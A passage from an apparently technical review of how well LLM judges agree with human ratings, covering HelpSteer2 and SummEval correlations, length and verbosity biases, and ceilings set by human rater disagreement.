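The SummEval prompt also contains two conflicting scales. Its instructions set a scale from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), but the answer format at the end specifies scores from 1 to 5. A judge that followed the first instruction would never give a 4 or a 5, which would lower its alpha even if it ranked the summaries well. The number of points on the scale also affects marginal reliability. When the researchers changed the engagingness scale on Topical-Chat from three points to five, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.92. Some of the variation between judges on SummEval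 may therefore reflect which instruction each one followed.

### Correlation and agreement on each attribute

The appendix to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* reports ordinary measures of agreement, which are easier to interpret. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation with HelpSteer2's human scores, followed by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
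|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.20 / −0.09 | 0.21 / −0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.48 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.40 / −0.13 | 0.31 / −0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.41 / −0.18 | 0.40 / −0.28 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.41 / 0.25 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.21 / −0.31 | 0.18 / −0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.26 / −0.31 | −0.03 / −0.62 |
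| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.10 | 0.27 / −0.33 | 0.31 / −0.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.17 | 0.36 / −0.08 | 0.40 / −0.15 |

The correlations are modest throughout and lower than the same judges' correlations on SummEval, which range from 0.40 to 0.75. Helpfulness and correctness have the highest average correlations, at 0.42 and 0.41. GPT-4o has the highest correlation on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but the smaller GPT-4o mini does slightly better on complexity and clearly better on verbosity.

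Every alpha for complexity and verbosity is negative, so the judges' scores were further from the human scores than chance would predict. The prompt is probably much of the reason. It asks whether a response is "appropriately detailed" instead of how long it is for the request, and it uses a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) for all five attributes. Under these instructions, a perfect one-word answer should get the highest score for verbosity instead of the lowest.

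The researchers describe this as the original HelpSteer2 prompt, but it contains none of the score descriptions from the raters' guidelines. HelpSteer2's scores run from 0 to 4, while the prompt's scale runs from 1 to 5. Unless the researchers added a point to the human scores, this difference would distort alpha but not the Pearson correlations.

The complexity result fits an earlier finding by Li and colleagues, who trained classifiers to distinguish LLM judges' ratings from human ones. When they examined which features helped the classifiers most on HelpSteer2, the complexity score showed the strongest bias. But the judges did not all have the same bias. When they mixed ratings from several judges, their classifier's F1 score fell from 99.8 to as low as 66.9 out of 100. A correction fitted to one judge may therefore not suit another.

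### Self-evaluation: predicting another model's scores

In the third study, *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2's five attributes to test whether a language model can predict how a judge will score its answer. They gave a few examples to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small 2025 model without the usual training as an assistant. The model then answered a prompt and rated its answer on the five attributes. GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, was the judge and rated the same answer.

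They measured how well the two sets of scores matched with

calibration = (1 − e/9)²

where e is the average gap between the model's score and the judge's, on a scale from 0 to 9. The model reached 0.63 on HelpSteer2's validation prompts before any training, which corresponds to an average gap of about 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues then alternated two kinds of training. In one, the model received a reward for good answers and accurate predictions. In the other, it learned GPT-5.4's actual scores. With only 160 different prompts, calibration rose to 0.73, or a gap of about 1.3 points. The first kind of training alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts.

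Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could largely predict the judge before training. As further evidence, they report that GPT-5.4's score was among the untrained model's five most likely scores 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice of five out of ten. But judges use some scores much more often than others, so a model could beat 50% by favouring common scores without assessing its answer.

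#### A better prompt on a different scale

The judge prompt handles descriptive attributes better than the prompt in the item response study does. It explains that a higher score is not always better, that complexity and verbosity are not "targets to maximize", and that verbosity depends on what the user asked for. When possible, it also includes other responses to the same user prompt with their human scores, to show how people used the scale.

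The prompt still differs from the guidelines. It defines each attribute in a few words and doesn't describe the individual scores. It defines complexity as intellectual depth, whereas the guidelines define it mainly by language. Its definition of coherence leaves out repetition. It tells the judge to lower correctness for missing facts but lacks the rule that a response with misleading or invented content cannot get a 3 out of 4.

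The scale is also inconsistent. According to the prompt, the human scores are the original 0-to-4 scores doubled, so they can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, while the judge can go up to 9. In one published example, GPT-5.4 gave a short, correct description of the AK-47 rifle a 9 for both correctness and coherence. Anyone comparing such scores with human ones would first have to decide whether a human 4 corresponds to an 8 or a 9.

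#### Results per attribute

Zhang and colleagues plot calibration per attribute only for two other prompt sets, Arena-Hard and WildBench. Training improved calibration on all five attributes there, especially those where the untrained model was weakest. Two published examples illustrate the problem. Each cell gives the model's own score, then GPT-5.4's.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
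|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK-47, before training | 8 / 2 | 8 / 1 | 8 / 8 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| AK-47, after training | 8 / 8 | 8 / 9 | 8 / 9 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Software fault, before training | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 4 |
| Software fault, after training | 5 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 7 / 8 | 4 / 3 | 6 / 7 |

The untrained model wrongly called the AK-47 a "bullpup" rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It also suggested clearing browser cookies to fix a fault in a desktop program. It gave itself an 8 for correctness both times. Its coherence scores matched GPT-5.4's exactly, but GPT-5.4 gave all four responses an 8 or a 9, so a model could match those scores without using the text.

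None of these results measure agreement with people, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested two other 2026 judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the trained model's predictions again matched the judges better than the untrained model's did. But the judges had different standards. For the trained model's responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, the average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence was about 6.3 out of 9 from GPT-5.4, 6.5 from Gemini and 5.4 from Claude. At least one judge's average must therefore have been several tenths of a point away from the average people would have given. Comparing all three judges' scores for HelpSteer2's original responses with the human ratings could show which.

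### Which attributes do judges track best?

Qwen3-Max did best on complexity and worst on correctness, while the seven judges in the item response study did best on helpfulness and correctness. The choice of test samples explains part of this difference. Correlations tend to be higher when human scores are more spread out, and in the full dataset correctness scores vary far more than those for coherence, complexity and verbosity. Sun and colleagues balanced their samples so that all four attributes had a standard deviation of about 1.41, which raised the correlations for coherence, complexity and verbosity most.

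The table gives estimates of what Qwen3-Max's correlations would be if the scores had the same spread as in the full dataset. The estimates assume that the judge's scores are linearly related to the human scores, with errors of the same size at every level.

| Attribute | Qwen3-Max, balanced samples | Qwen3-Max, estimate for the full dataset | GPT-4o, item response study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
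| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Complexity | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Verbosity | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The estimates are much closer to GPT-4o's results, although complexity is still the attribute Qwen3-Max judges best. The remaining difference could come from the models, the prompts or the small samples.

Agreement on actual complexity scores seems to depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen3-Max had an alpha of 0.76, presumably with the official score descriptions, while all seven judges in the item response study had negative alphas when asked only how sophisticated the response was. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is not controlled, but including the official descriptions is an easy precaution. Even with those descriptions, Qwen3-Max had an alpha of only 0.15 on verbosity, so a researcher who needs actual verbosity scores should also calibrate the judge on human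 ratings.

For correctness, however, calibration would hardly help, because Qwen3-Max's alpha (0.40) was close to its correlation (0.43). BoRP reached a correlation of only 0.55 even after training on 1,200 human ratings. To rate correctness, a model has to know the facts and notice what is missing, which it can't learn from a better scale or more examples of human scores.

Asking the judge several times reduces only random error. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) introduces a method that queries the judge more often about the responses whose scores vary most between queries. On four HelpSteer2 attributes, it matched the accuracy of the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many queries, and more accurate averages correlated better with human ratings. But accuracy here means closeness to the score the judge would give on average, which may be wrong.

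In one of their HelpSteer2 examples, a user asked whether they could give ChatGPT information in a chat so that it would answer better. The response wrongly called this "training" the model, which does not retrain itself on what someone types into a chat, but the judge's rationale described the content as "accurate and up-to-date". If the judge makes this mistake consistently, averaging more of its answers will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

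## Length and verbosity as confounds

A judge that prefers long texts can look better than it is on one dataset and worse on another, depending on whether each dataset's annotators gave long texts higher scores. This effect is easier to trace if we separate three things that studies often call length or verbosity.

A computer can measure character count without understanding the text. HelpSteer's raters scored verbosity as how long or detailed a response is relative to what the user asked for. Length preference is a judge's tendency to give longer texts higher scores for something else, such as helpfulness, or to choose them in comparisons. A judge may score verbosity accurately and still have a strong length preference, or misjudge verbosity without having one, as Qwen3-Max may have done on HelpSteer2.

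### Word count as a rival to SummEval's metrics

Fabbri and colleagues compared each system's average summary length with the experts' scores, as they did for the quality metrics. The table shows system-level Kendall correlations for length and for three metrics they suspect of favouring longer summaries. S³ combines several older metrics using weights learned from human ratings. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model with tasks on the article's text, and SUPERT compares the summary with important sentences from the article.

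| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| S³ (pyramid version) | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| SUPERT | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Summary length does not predict coherence, but it predicts consistency better than ROUGE-L (0.15) or BertScore's F-score (0.04). In 97 of the 136 pairs of systems, the system with longer summaries also had the higher consistency score. Even with so few systems, a metric that compares wording or meaning should do clearly better than a word count.

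The correlations for S³ are all within 0.09 of those for length, so they are little evidence that S³ measures anything other than length. The two systems with the longest summaries, REFRESH and RNES (115 and 100 words on average), also had the two highest scores on S³, BLANC and SUPERT.

#### The link runs through copying

Longer summaries are more consistent, even though every extra sentence is another chance to get a fact wrong. The likely reason is copying, which has an even stronger link to consistency (0.65) than length does. Systems that copy whole sentences can't shorten them, so their summaries tend to be longer.

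The published averages allow a rough test. For 15 of the systems, the paper gives expert scores, length and copying for the same version, although the lengths apparently cover more articles than the 100 the experts rated. The table shows Kendall correlations with consistency, calculated from those averages.

| Systems | Length | Length of copied passages |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| The 11 abstractive systems | 0.02 | 0.49 |

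The correlation between length and consistency disappears without the four extractive systems. Those four wrote longer summaries than any abstractive system (an average of 88 words, against 66 for the abstractive group) and had higher consistency scores. Ranking the abstractive systems by length puts 28 pairs in the same order as their consistency scores and 27 in the opposite order. Improve-abs wrote the longest summaries in this group, at 76 words, and had by far the lowest consistency. T5 averaged 60 words and scored 4.93 for consistency.

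A judge that favoured long or heavily copied summaries could appear to detect factual errors in SummEval. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the judge's correlation with human consistency ratings for the abstractive systems alone.

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found evidence that model-based metrics that score a text without a human-written reference may rely on word overlap, length and perplexity. The metrics also made many errors when ranking the best abstractive systems of the time. Most LLM judges work without a reference too, so they need to be checked for the same problems.

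### Length and helpfulness in the HelpSteer datasets

The number of characters in a response has a Pearson correlation with its helpfulness score of 0.20 in HelpSteer and 0.08 in HelpSteer2. Length therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance in helpfulness in HelpSteer and less than 1% in HelpSteer2.

These correlations are small, but a length preference affects a judge's results differently on the two datasets. On HelpSteer, the preference tends to push the judge's scores in the same direction as the human scores, so it can raise the correlation between them. On HelpSteer2, length has almost nothing to do with human scores, so the preference mostly adds noise and lowers that correlation.

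Partial correlation estimates how closely the judge and the human raters would agree among responses of the same length:

r(judge, human | length) = (r_jh − r_jl × r_hl) / √( (1 − r_jl²)(1 − r_hl²) )

Let r_jh be the judge's correlation with human scores, r_jl its correlation with length, and r_hl the correlation between human scores and length. Suppose a judge's helpfulness scores correlate at 0.40 with human helpfulness scores and at 0.50 with character count on both datasets.

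- HelpSteer: (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.195) / √(0.75 × 0.962) = 0.36
- HelpSteer2: (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.085) / √(0.75 × 0.993) = 0.41

The judge looks equally good on both datasets, but on HelpSteer part of its result comes from its length preference. On HelpSteer2, it reached 0.40 despite that preference. With these figures, the preference has no net effect on the judge's result when length correlates with helpfulness at about 0.11.

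By the same formula, if a judge's partial correlation were 0.36 on both datasets and its correlation with length were still 0.50, its ordinary correlation would be 0.40 on HelpSteer and 0.35 on HelpSteer2. Someone who saw only the ordinary correlations might conclude that the judge was worse at assessing the HelpSteer2 responses, even though its underlying ability had not changed.

A researcher using this method should calculate all three correlations on the responses the judge scored, since length and helpfulness may be related differently in a selected sample than in the full dataset. Comparing responses to the same prompt is also better. Some prompts call for one word and others for an essay, so correlations over the whole dataset mix differences between prompts with differences between answers. Both datasets have more than one response per prompt, so the researcher can take responses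 to the same prompt and correlate their differences in score with their differences in length.

#### When length is part of quality

Controlling for length can also understate a judge's skill. Incomplete responses lose points for correctness in HelpSteer, and they tend to be short. A judge that correctly penalizes omissions will therefore give longer responses higher scores, but the partial correlation treats some of this as a length preference. Partial correlation also assumes linear relationships, so it can miss a judge's tendency to give low scores to both very short and very long responses. Reporting the ordinary and partial correlations together is safest.

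Wang and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they used GPT-4 to score the finished assistants on MT-Bench in 2023. Across the nine versions in their training experiments, the GPT-4 score correlated at 0.80 with average response length. Much of this comes from the version trained without any attribute scores, which wrote the shortest responses and got the lowest score; without that version, the correlation falls to 0.41.

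GPT-4 may have favoured long responses, or better training may have produced fuller ones. A separate comparison suggests that length was not decisive. Meta's Llama 2 Chat wrote longer responses than the full HelpSteer assistant (1,351 characters against 1,193) but scored lower (6.86 against 7.54). Human volunteers also preferred the HelpSteer assistant, which won 57.5% of their comparisons between the two.

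### Does a verbosity score measure more than length?

A judge should take length into account when it scores verbosity. But if its scores correlate at 0.60 with human verbosity scores, and character count also reaches 0.60 on the same responses, the judge's correlation does not show that it does more than measure length. A study of verbosity should report the correlation for character count as a baseline.

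A judge that only equals the character-count baseline may still measure something that character count misses. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.70 with character count, their partial correlation with human verbosity scores, controlling for character count, is 0.32. If they correlate at 0.95, the partial correlation is only 0.12, and the judge is doing little more than estimating length.

A more direct test is to compare pairs of responses with nearly equal character counts but human verbosity scores at least two points apart. For example, one might be a sixty-character answer to a yes-or-no question and the other a sixty-character answer to a request for a detailed explanation. The judge should give the first a higher verbosity score. Counting characters would order such pairs correctly only about half the time.

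#### Reversed scales

A judge may also treat verbosity as a fault, or score how suitable the length is. The example shows how this affects the Pearson correlation for five responses with human verbosity scores from 0 to 4.

| Judge's approach | Human score 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows HelpSteer's scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Treats verbosity as a fault | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
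| Rewards suitable length | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The judge that treats verbosity as a fault ranks the responses in exactly reverse order, so subtracting each of its scores from 4 would correct them. No similar conversion can correct the judge that rewards suitable length, because it gives the shortest and the longest response the same score. Asking a judge whether a response is "appropriately detailed", as in the item response study's prompt, encourages this second mistake.

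Comparing a judge's verbosity scores with character counts is a quick way to check whether it has misread the scale. If the scores fall as responses get longer, the judge has probably reversed the scale. If they hardly change with length, it may be giving higher scores to responses of suitable length. In either case, the researcher should correct the prompt and score the responses again, because a judge may mix these approaches and flipping the scores would fix only some of them.

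### Padding and cutting answers

A correlation with length does not show that length caused the judge's scores. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for a causal effect more directly by changing the length of answers. Between April and June 2025, five judges compared two answers to the same question and either picked one or called a tie.

For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178. The expanded version was meant to elaborate without adding facts. Length bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer from about 485 words to about 182, so the longer answer was more complete.

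The table shows length bias with three prompts. The combined method adds a list of five criteria to the step-by-step reasoning. It also runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The last column shows how often the judge, given the plain prompt, preferred the complete answer to the cut one.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined method | Complete answer preferred |
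|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of quality, while Claude and GPT-4o are more sensitive to quality. The differences between judges are less certain than this suggests. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can reach 0.28, so only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers with the plain prompt.

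Even Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not judge by length alone. Llama's bias of 0.44 means that it chose the longer answer in at most 72% of the padded pairs, compared with 88% of the pairs with a cut answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer in at most 70% of the padded pairs and 100% of the pairs with a cut answer. The longer answer was nearly three times as long as the shorter one in both tests, so the judges were probably responding to completeness as well.

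More elaborate prompts can bring a judge closer to human preferences overall while increasing its bias toward longer answers. Averaged over the five judges, length bias rose from 0.18 with the plain prompt to 0.30 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.33 with the combined method. Yet the combined method also raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%.

One weakness of the padding test is that the supposed expansion was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the longer answer was not always the padded one. Readers might also find some of the elaboration useful. Soumik's small human study covered formatting, not length, so it cannot show whether people would have called the padding test's pairs ties.

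Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown (headings, lists and bold text) to plain prose with the same content. Their bias towards markdown ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, and Claude's was 0.68 even though it showed no preference for length. Long answers often contain more headings and lists, so an apparent length preference in ordinary data may partly be a preference for formatting.

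Researchers could adapt the padding test to HelpSteer2 by adding filler to some responses and having the judge score all five attributes again. Verbosity scores should rise, but correctness scores should stay about the same as long as the filler adds no errors. An increase in correctness scores would be good evidence that the judge prefers longer responses.

### Judges agree on which answer is wordier

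Judges may choose different answers because they notice different things or because they care about different things. In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues separated these two possibilities. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, including 4,000 from HelpSteer2. Each judge chose the better answer overall and decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including verbosity.

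Pairs of judges agreed 96.5% of the time on which answer was more verbose, and 96.2% of the time even when they disagreed about which answer was better. These figures come from the main analysis, which excludes two small judges that mostly chose whichever answer came second. It counts an attribute comparison only if each judge gave the same verdict in both orders of the answers.

Agreement on conciseness was only 82.5%, so the judges do not treat it as the exact opposite of verbosity. A concise answer must be short but still say enough, and judges can reasonably disagree about what is enough. HelpSteer's verbosity scale does not depend on whether a response says enough, so a judge prompt for it should avoid asking how concise the response is.

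The high agreement on verbosity does not show that judges can reproduce HelpSteer's scores. It covers only the 56% of verbosity comparisons in which both judges gave stable verdicts, and these are the clearer cases. The task was also easier than HelpSteer's, because judges can compare two answers to the same question without working out how much detail the question needs, and the longer answer is usually more verbose. Judges could agree almost perfectly on which answer is more verbose and still disagree about whether a response deserves a 2 or a 4.

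#### How much verbosity matters to each judge

Cao and colleagues then used each judge's attribute verdicts to predict its overall choices. The weight for verbosity measures how much verbosity affects the prediction when the other 86 attributes stay the same. This weight varied across judges about 3.6 times as much as random error in the estimates would produce. Judges therefore seem to recognise the wordier answer similarly but differ in how much they reward or penalise it. The verbosity weight captures only part of a judge's length preference, because detail, elaboration and other attributes related to length have their own weights.

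How often the wordier answer is the preferred one also depends heavily on the dataset. A judge that always chose it would match 79% of the labels in Nectar, a collection of preferences from an AI model, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in the same way, but by much less.

### Correcting scores for length

Researchers can also correct for length after the judge has made its choices. Soumik cites the length-controlled win rates that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. The general idea is to estimate how much length affects a judge's choices, then predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long.

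This kind of length correction works well only if the data include enough good short answers and bad long ones. If nearly all the good answers are long, researchers cannot reliably separate the effect of length from that of quality. Like partial correlation, the correction may also penalise answers that are longer because they are more complete.

Some methods build the correction into the score. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) proposes a summary metric with the length penalty

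penalty factor = 1 / (1 + e^(20s/d − 10))

where s is the length of the summary and d is the length of the article. A factor of 1 means no penalty. A summary half as long as its article gets a factor of 0.5, and one that is 60% as long gets 0.12. But even RNES, which wrote the longest summaries of the systems that SummEval's experts rated, averaged only about an eighth of the article's length. Its factor would be above 0.999. The penalty would stop a system from getting a high score by copying most of the article, but it would not offset a preference for a 100-word summary over a 60-word one.

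Cao and colleagues instead kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights for them from labelled examples in each dataset. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on held-out examples. The method can reduce a judge's preference for verbose answers if the labels do not reward them, but it can also strengthen that preference because the new weights reproduce any length bias in the labels.

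## Weak human agreement and the limit it sets on judge scores

Even a judge with no length preference could not match human scores perfectly, because every score depends partly on who rated the text. Three other raters might have given a different average, and a judge cannot match both averages. This limits how high a judge's correlation with human scores can go, and the limit is lower for criteria on which raters agree less.

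### Calculating the ceiling

Suppose each rating is the text's true score plus a random error. If the true scores have variance T and each rater's errors have variance E, the correlation between two raters is

r = T / (T + E)

This is the reliability of one rater. HelpSteer2's published scores are averages of three ratings. Averaging leaves T unchanged but cuts the variance of the errors to E/3, so the reliability of the average is

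R = T / (T + E/3) = 3r / (1 + 2r)

The right-hand side is the Spearman-Brown formula for three raters. A perfect judge, which would return the true score for every text, would have a correlation of √R with the human averages. This is below 1 only because of the errors in the human scores. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares language models' ratings with people's, uses the same method. It also estimates the ceilings by correlating the scores of two separate groups of four raters, and the results differed by no more than 0.005.

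Wang and colleagues report a final weighted kappa of 0.428 for coherence in HelpSteer2. If this kappa is treated as r, R is 0.69 and the ceiling is 0.83. The table shows the ceilings for all five attributes, calculated from the final kappas and from those of the initial collection. The last column gives GPT-4o's Pearson correlations from the item response study.

| Attribute | Ceiling, final kappa | Ceiling, initial kappa | One more rater, final kappa | GPT-4o |
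|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Complexity | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Verbosity | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Rater noise explains little of the gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores. Dividing a judge's correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be if the human scores had no noise. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.51 on helpfulness and 0.47 on coherence, not much higher than the uncorrected correlations.

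Individual raters do not reach the ceiling either. The column for one more rater uses the formula √(r × R) to estimate how well a new person's ratings would correlate with the average of the other three. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), eighty people rated the fluency of language learners' speech, and their average was so reliable that the ceiling was 0.99. A single rater's correlation with that average was only 0.62, close to the 0.60 that the formula predicted. A judge that scored 0.70 would be better than a typical rater but far below the ceiling.

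#### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent of one another and of the judge's. If the raters and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the judge can exceed the ceiling by making the same mistakes. Kappa also only approximates r, because it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Counting them is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where different people rated different responses, so a strict rater lowered some scores but not others. Rounding the published scores to whole numbers adds a little more error.

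Filtering is a bigger problem, because it raised the final kappas. For coherence, the initial kappa gives a ceiling of 0.62, which fits ordinary raters better, but the published scores come from the filtered ratings. The real ceiling for those scores is probably between 0.62 and 0.83.

Collecting more ratings per response raises the ceiling without discarding any. With ten raters per response and the initial kappa, the ceiling for coherence would be 0.82, almost the same as with three raters after filtering. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) similarly found that the ceiling for ratings of how safe streets look rose from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten. The original HelpSteer has only one rating per response. If its raters were as consistent as HelpSteer2's before the final filter, its ceiling for coherence would be between 0.41 and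 0.62.

A ceiling is also only as certain as the reliability estimate behind it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges against workers' ratings, calculates a ceiling of about 0.30 for averages by occupation. Given the paper's interval for the correlation between two halves of the raters, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. The paper calls its ceiling "assumption-dependent context", not a universal limit.

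For SummEval, *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports alphas of 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance among the three experts, which give ceilings of about 0.89 and 0.82. Both alphas are well below the 0.71 that Fabbri and colleagues reported after the second round, perhaps because that figure pools all four criteria. The experts generally all score coherence lower than fluency, and pooling counts this as agreement. GPT-4's scores from G-Eval had Spearman correlations of 0.57 and 0.59 with the experts' averages, well below these ceilings.

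### When most scores are nearly the same

Coherence has a low ceiling and a low kappa because most responses in HelpSteer2 are about equally coherent, an effect called restricted range. The table gives a rough estimate of its size. Multiplying the variance of the published scores by R gives the variance of the true scores, and the remaining variance is a third of one rater's error variance.

| Attribute | Variance of published scores | Variance of true scores | Error variance of one rater |
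|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.61 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Coherence | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The estimated noise is the same for both attributes, but on coherence it hides more of the difference between responses.

A narrow range would lower a judge's correlation even if the human scores were free of noise. Suppose a judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of one point. If the true scores have a standard deviation of s, its correlation with them is

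correlation = s / √(s² + 1)

The judge's correlation is 0.79 for helpfulness, which has a published standard deviation of 1.27, and 0.54 for coherence, which has one of 0.65, even though the judge is equally accurate in points on both. Dividing by the ceiling does not correct for this, because the errors come from the judge and not from disagreement among the human raters. A researcher comparing a judge's accuracy across attributes should therefore report its average error in points as well as its correlation.

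Choosing texts with a wider range of scores has the opposite effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people and judges on 300 samples chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores. The paper cautions that this wider range raises the agreement figures and that they apply only to those samples.

### How a judge can look better where people disagree

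Noisier human scores lower the ceiling on a judge's score, which should make the judge look worse. Elangovan and colleagues found that they can also make a judge look as good as a person. The researchers grouped texts by how much the human raters agreed. Within each group, they compared the alpha among the raters with the alpha between the judge and the majority or median human score.

They tested judges on SummEval and several other datasets, including MNLI, in which five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another. Each judge gave up to 20 answers per text, and the researchers used the most common answer or the median. The judge is Claude 3 Sonnet in the MNLI rows and Mistral Large 2 in the SummEval rows. Both models are from 2024.

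| Texts | Share of texts | Alpha among people | Alpha, judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MNLI, all five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MNLI, four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| MNLI, less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| SummEval relevance, all | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SummEval relevance, all three agree | 14% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| SummEval relevance, all three differ | 19% | −0.09 | 0.32 |
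| SummEval coherence, all | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| SummEval coherence, all three agree | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| SummEval coherence, all three differ | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Across all of MNLI, Sonnet seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with one another. But on texts where all five people gave the same answer, which leaves little doubt about the correct one, Sonnet falls clearly short of human agreement. This doesn't show in the overall figure because disputed texts lower agreement among people more than they lower Sonnet's agreement with them.

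Chehbouni and colleagues base their warning about artificially high correlations on this work, but the correlations are mostly high only in comparison with human agreement. On MNLI and on SummEval's relevance ratings, the judge agrees less with people as people disagree more with each other, as expected if human disagreement limits judge scores. Mistral's Spearman correlation for relevance was 0.71 where the experts were unanimous and 0.42 where all three differed.

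Coherence is an exception, since Mistral's alpha was higher on the disputed summaries, probably because Mistral rarely used the ends of the scale. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median score was 5 for more than 24% of summaries. People agree most at the ends of the scale, so this lowered Mistral's alpha most on the unanimous summaries. Its Spearman correlation, which ignores such differences in level, was slightly higher on the unanimous summaries (0.62) than on the disputed ones (0.57).

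#### How both effects can hold

Part of the gap between the two alphas comes from sorting the texts by whether people agreed on them, which guarantees perfect human agreement in one group and poor agreement in the other. The comparison also favours the judge, because it measures the judge against a combined human score, which contains less noise than the individual scores each person is measured against. When Elangovan and colleagues compared Mistral with a single expert on the disputed summaries, its Spearman correlation for relevance fell from 0.42 to about 0.2.

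The ceiling formula shows how this can mislead. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.55 with the true scores for both coherence and helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

| Comparison | Coherence | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| The judge with the average of three raters | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| One more rater with the average of three raters | 0.54 | 0.85 |

On coherence, noise lowers the judge's correlation from 0.55 to 0.46, but the judge still appears to do better than people, whose ratings correlate with each other at only 0.43. On helpfulness, the same judge appears to do much worse than people. The fair comparison is with the last row, and the judge scores below it on both attributes.

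Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a judge that chose its labels at random. If a task has only two possible labels and two people disagree, the judge's label must match one of theirs, so the random judge does no worse than they do. The random judge looked competitive when people disagreed on many of the simulated texts, but clearly failed when they agreed on most of them. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately for texts with high and low human agreement. They reused existing prompts without adapting them to each model, so their figures should not be used to rank judges.

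### A replication with agreement near zero

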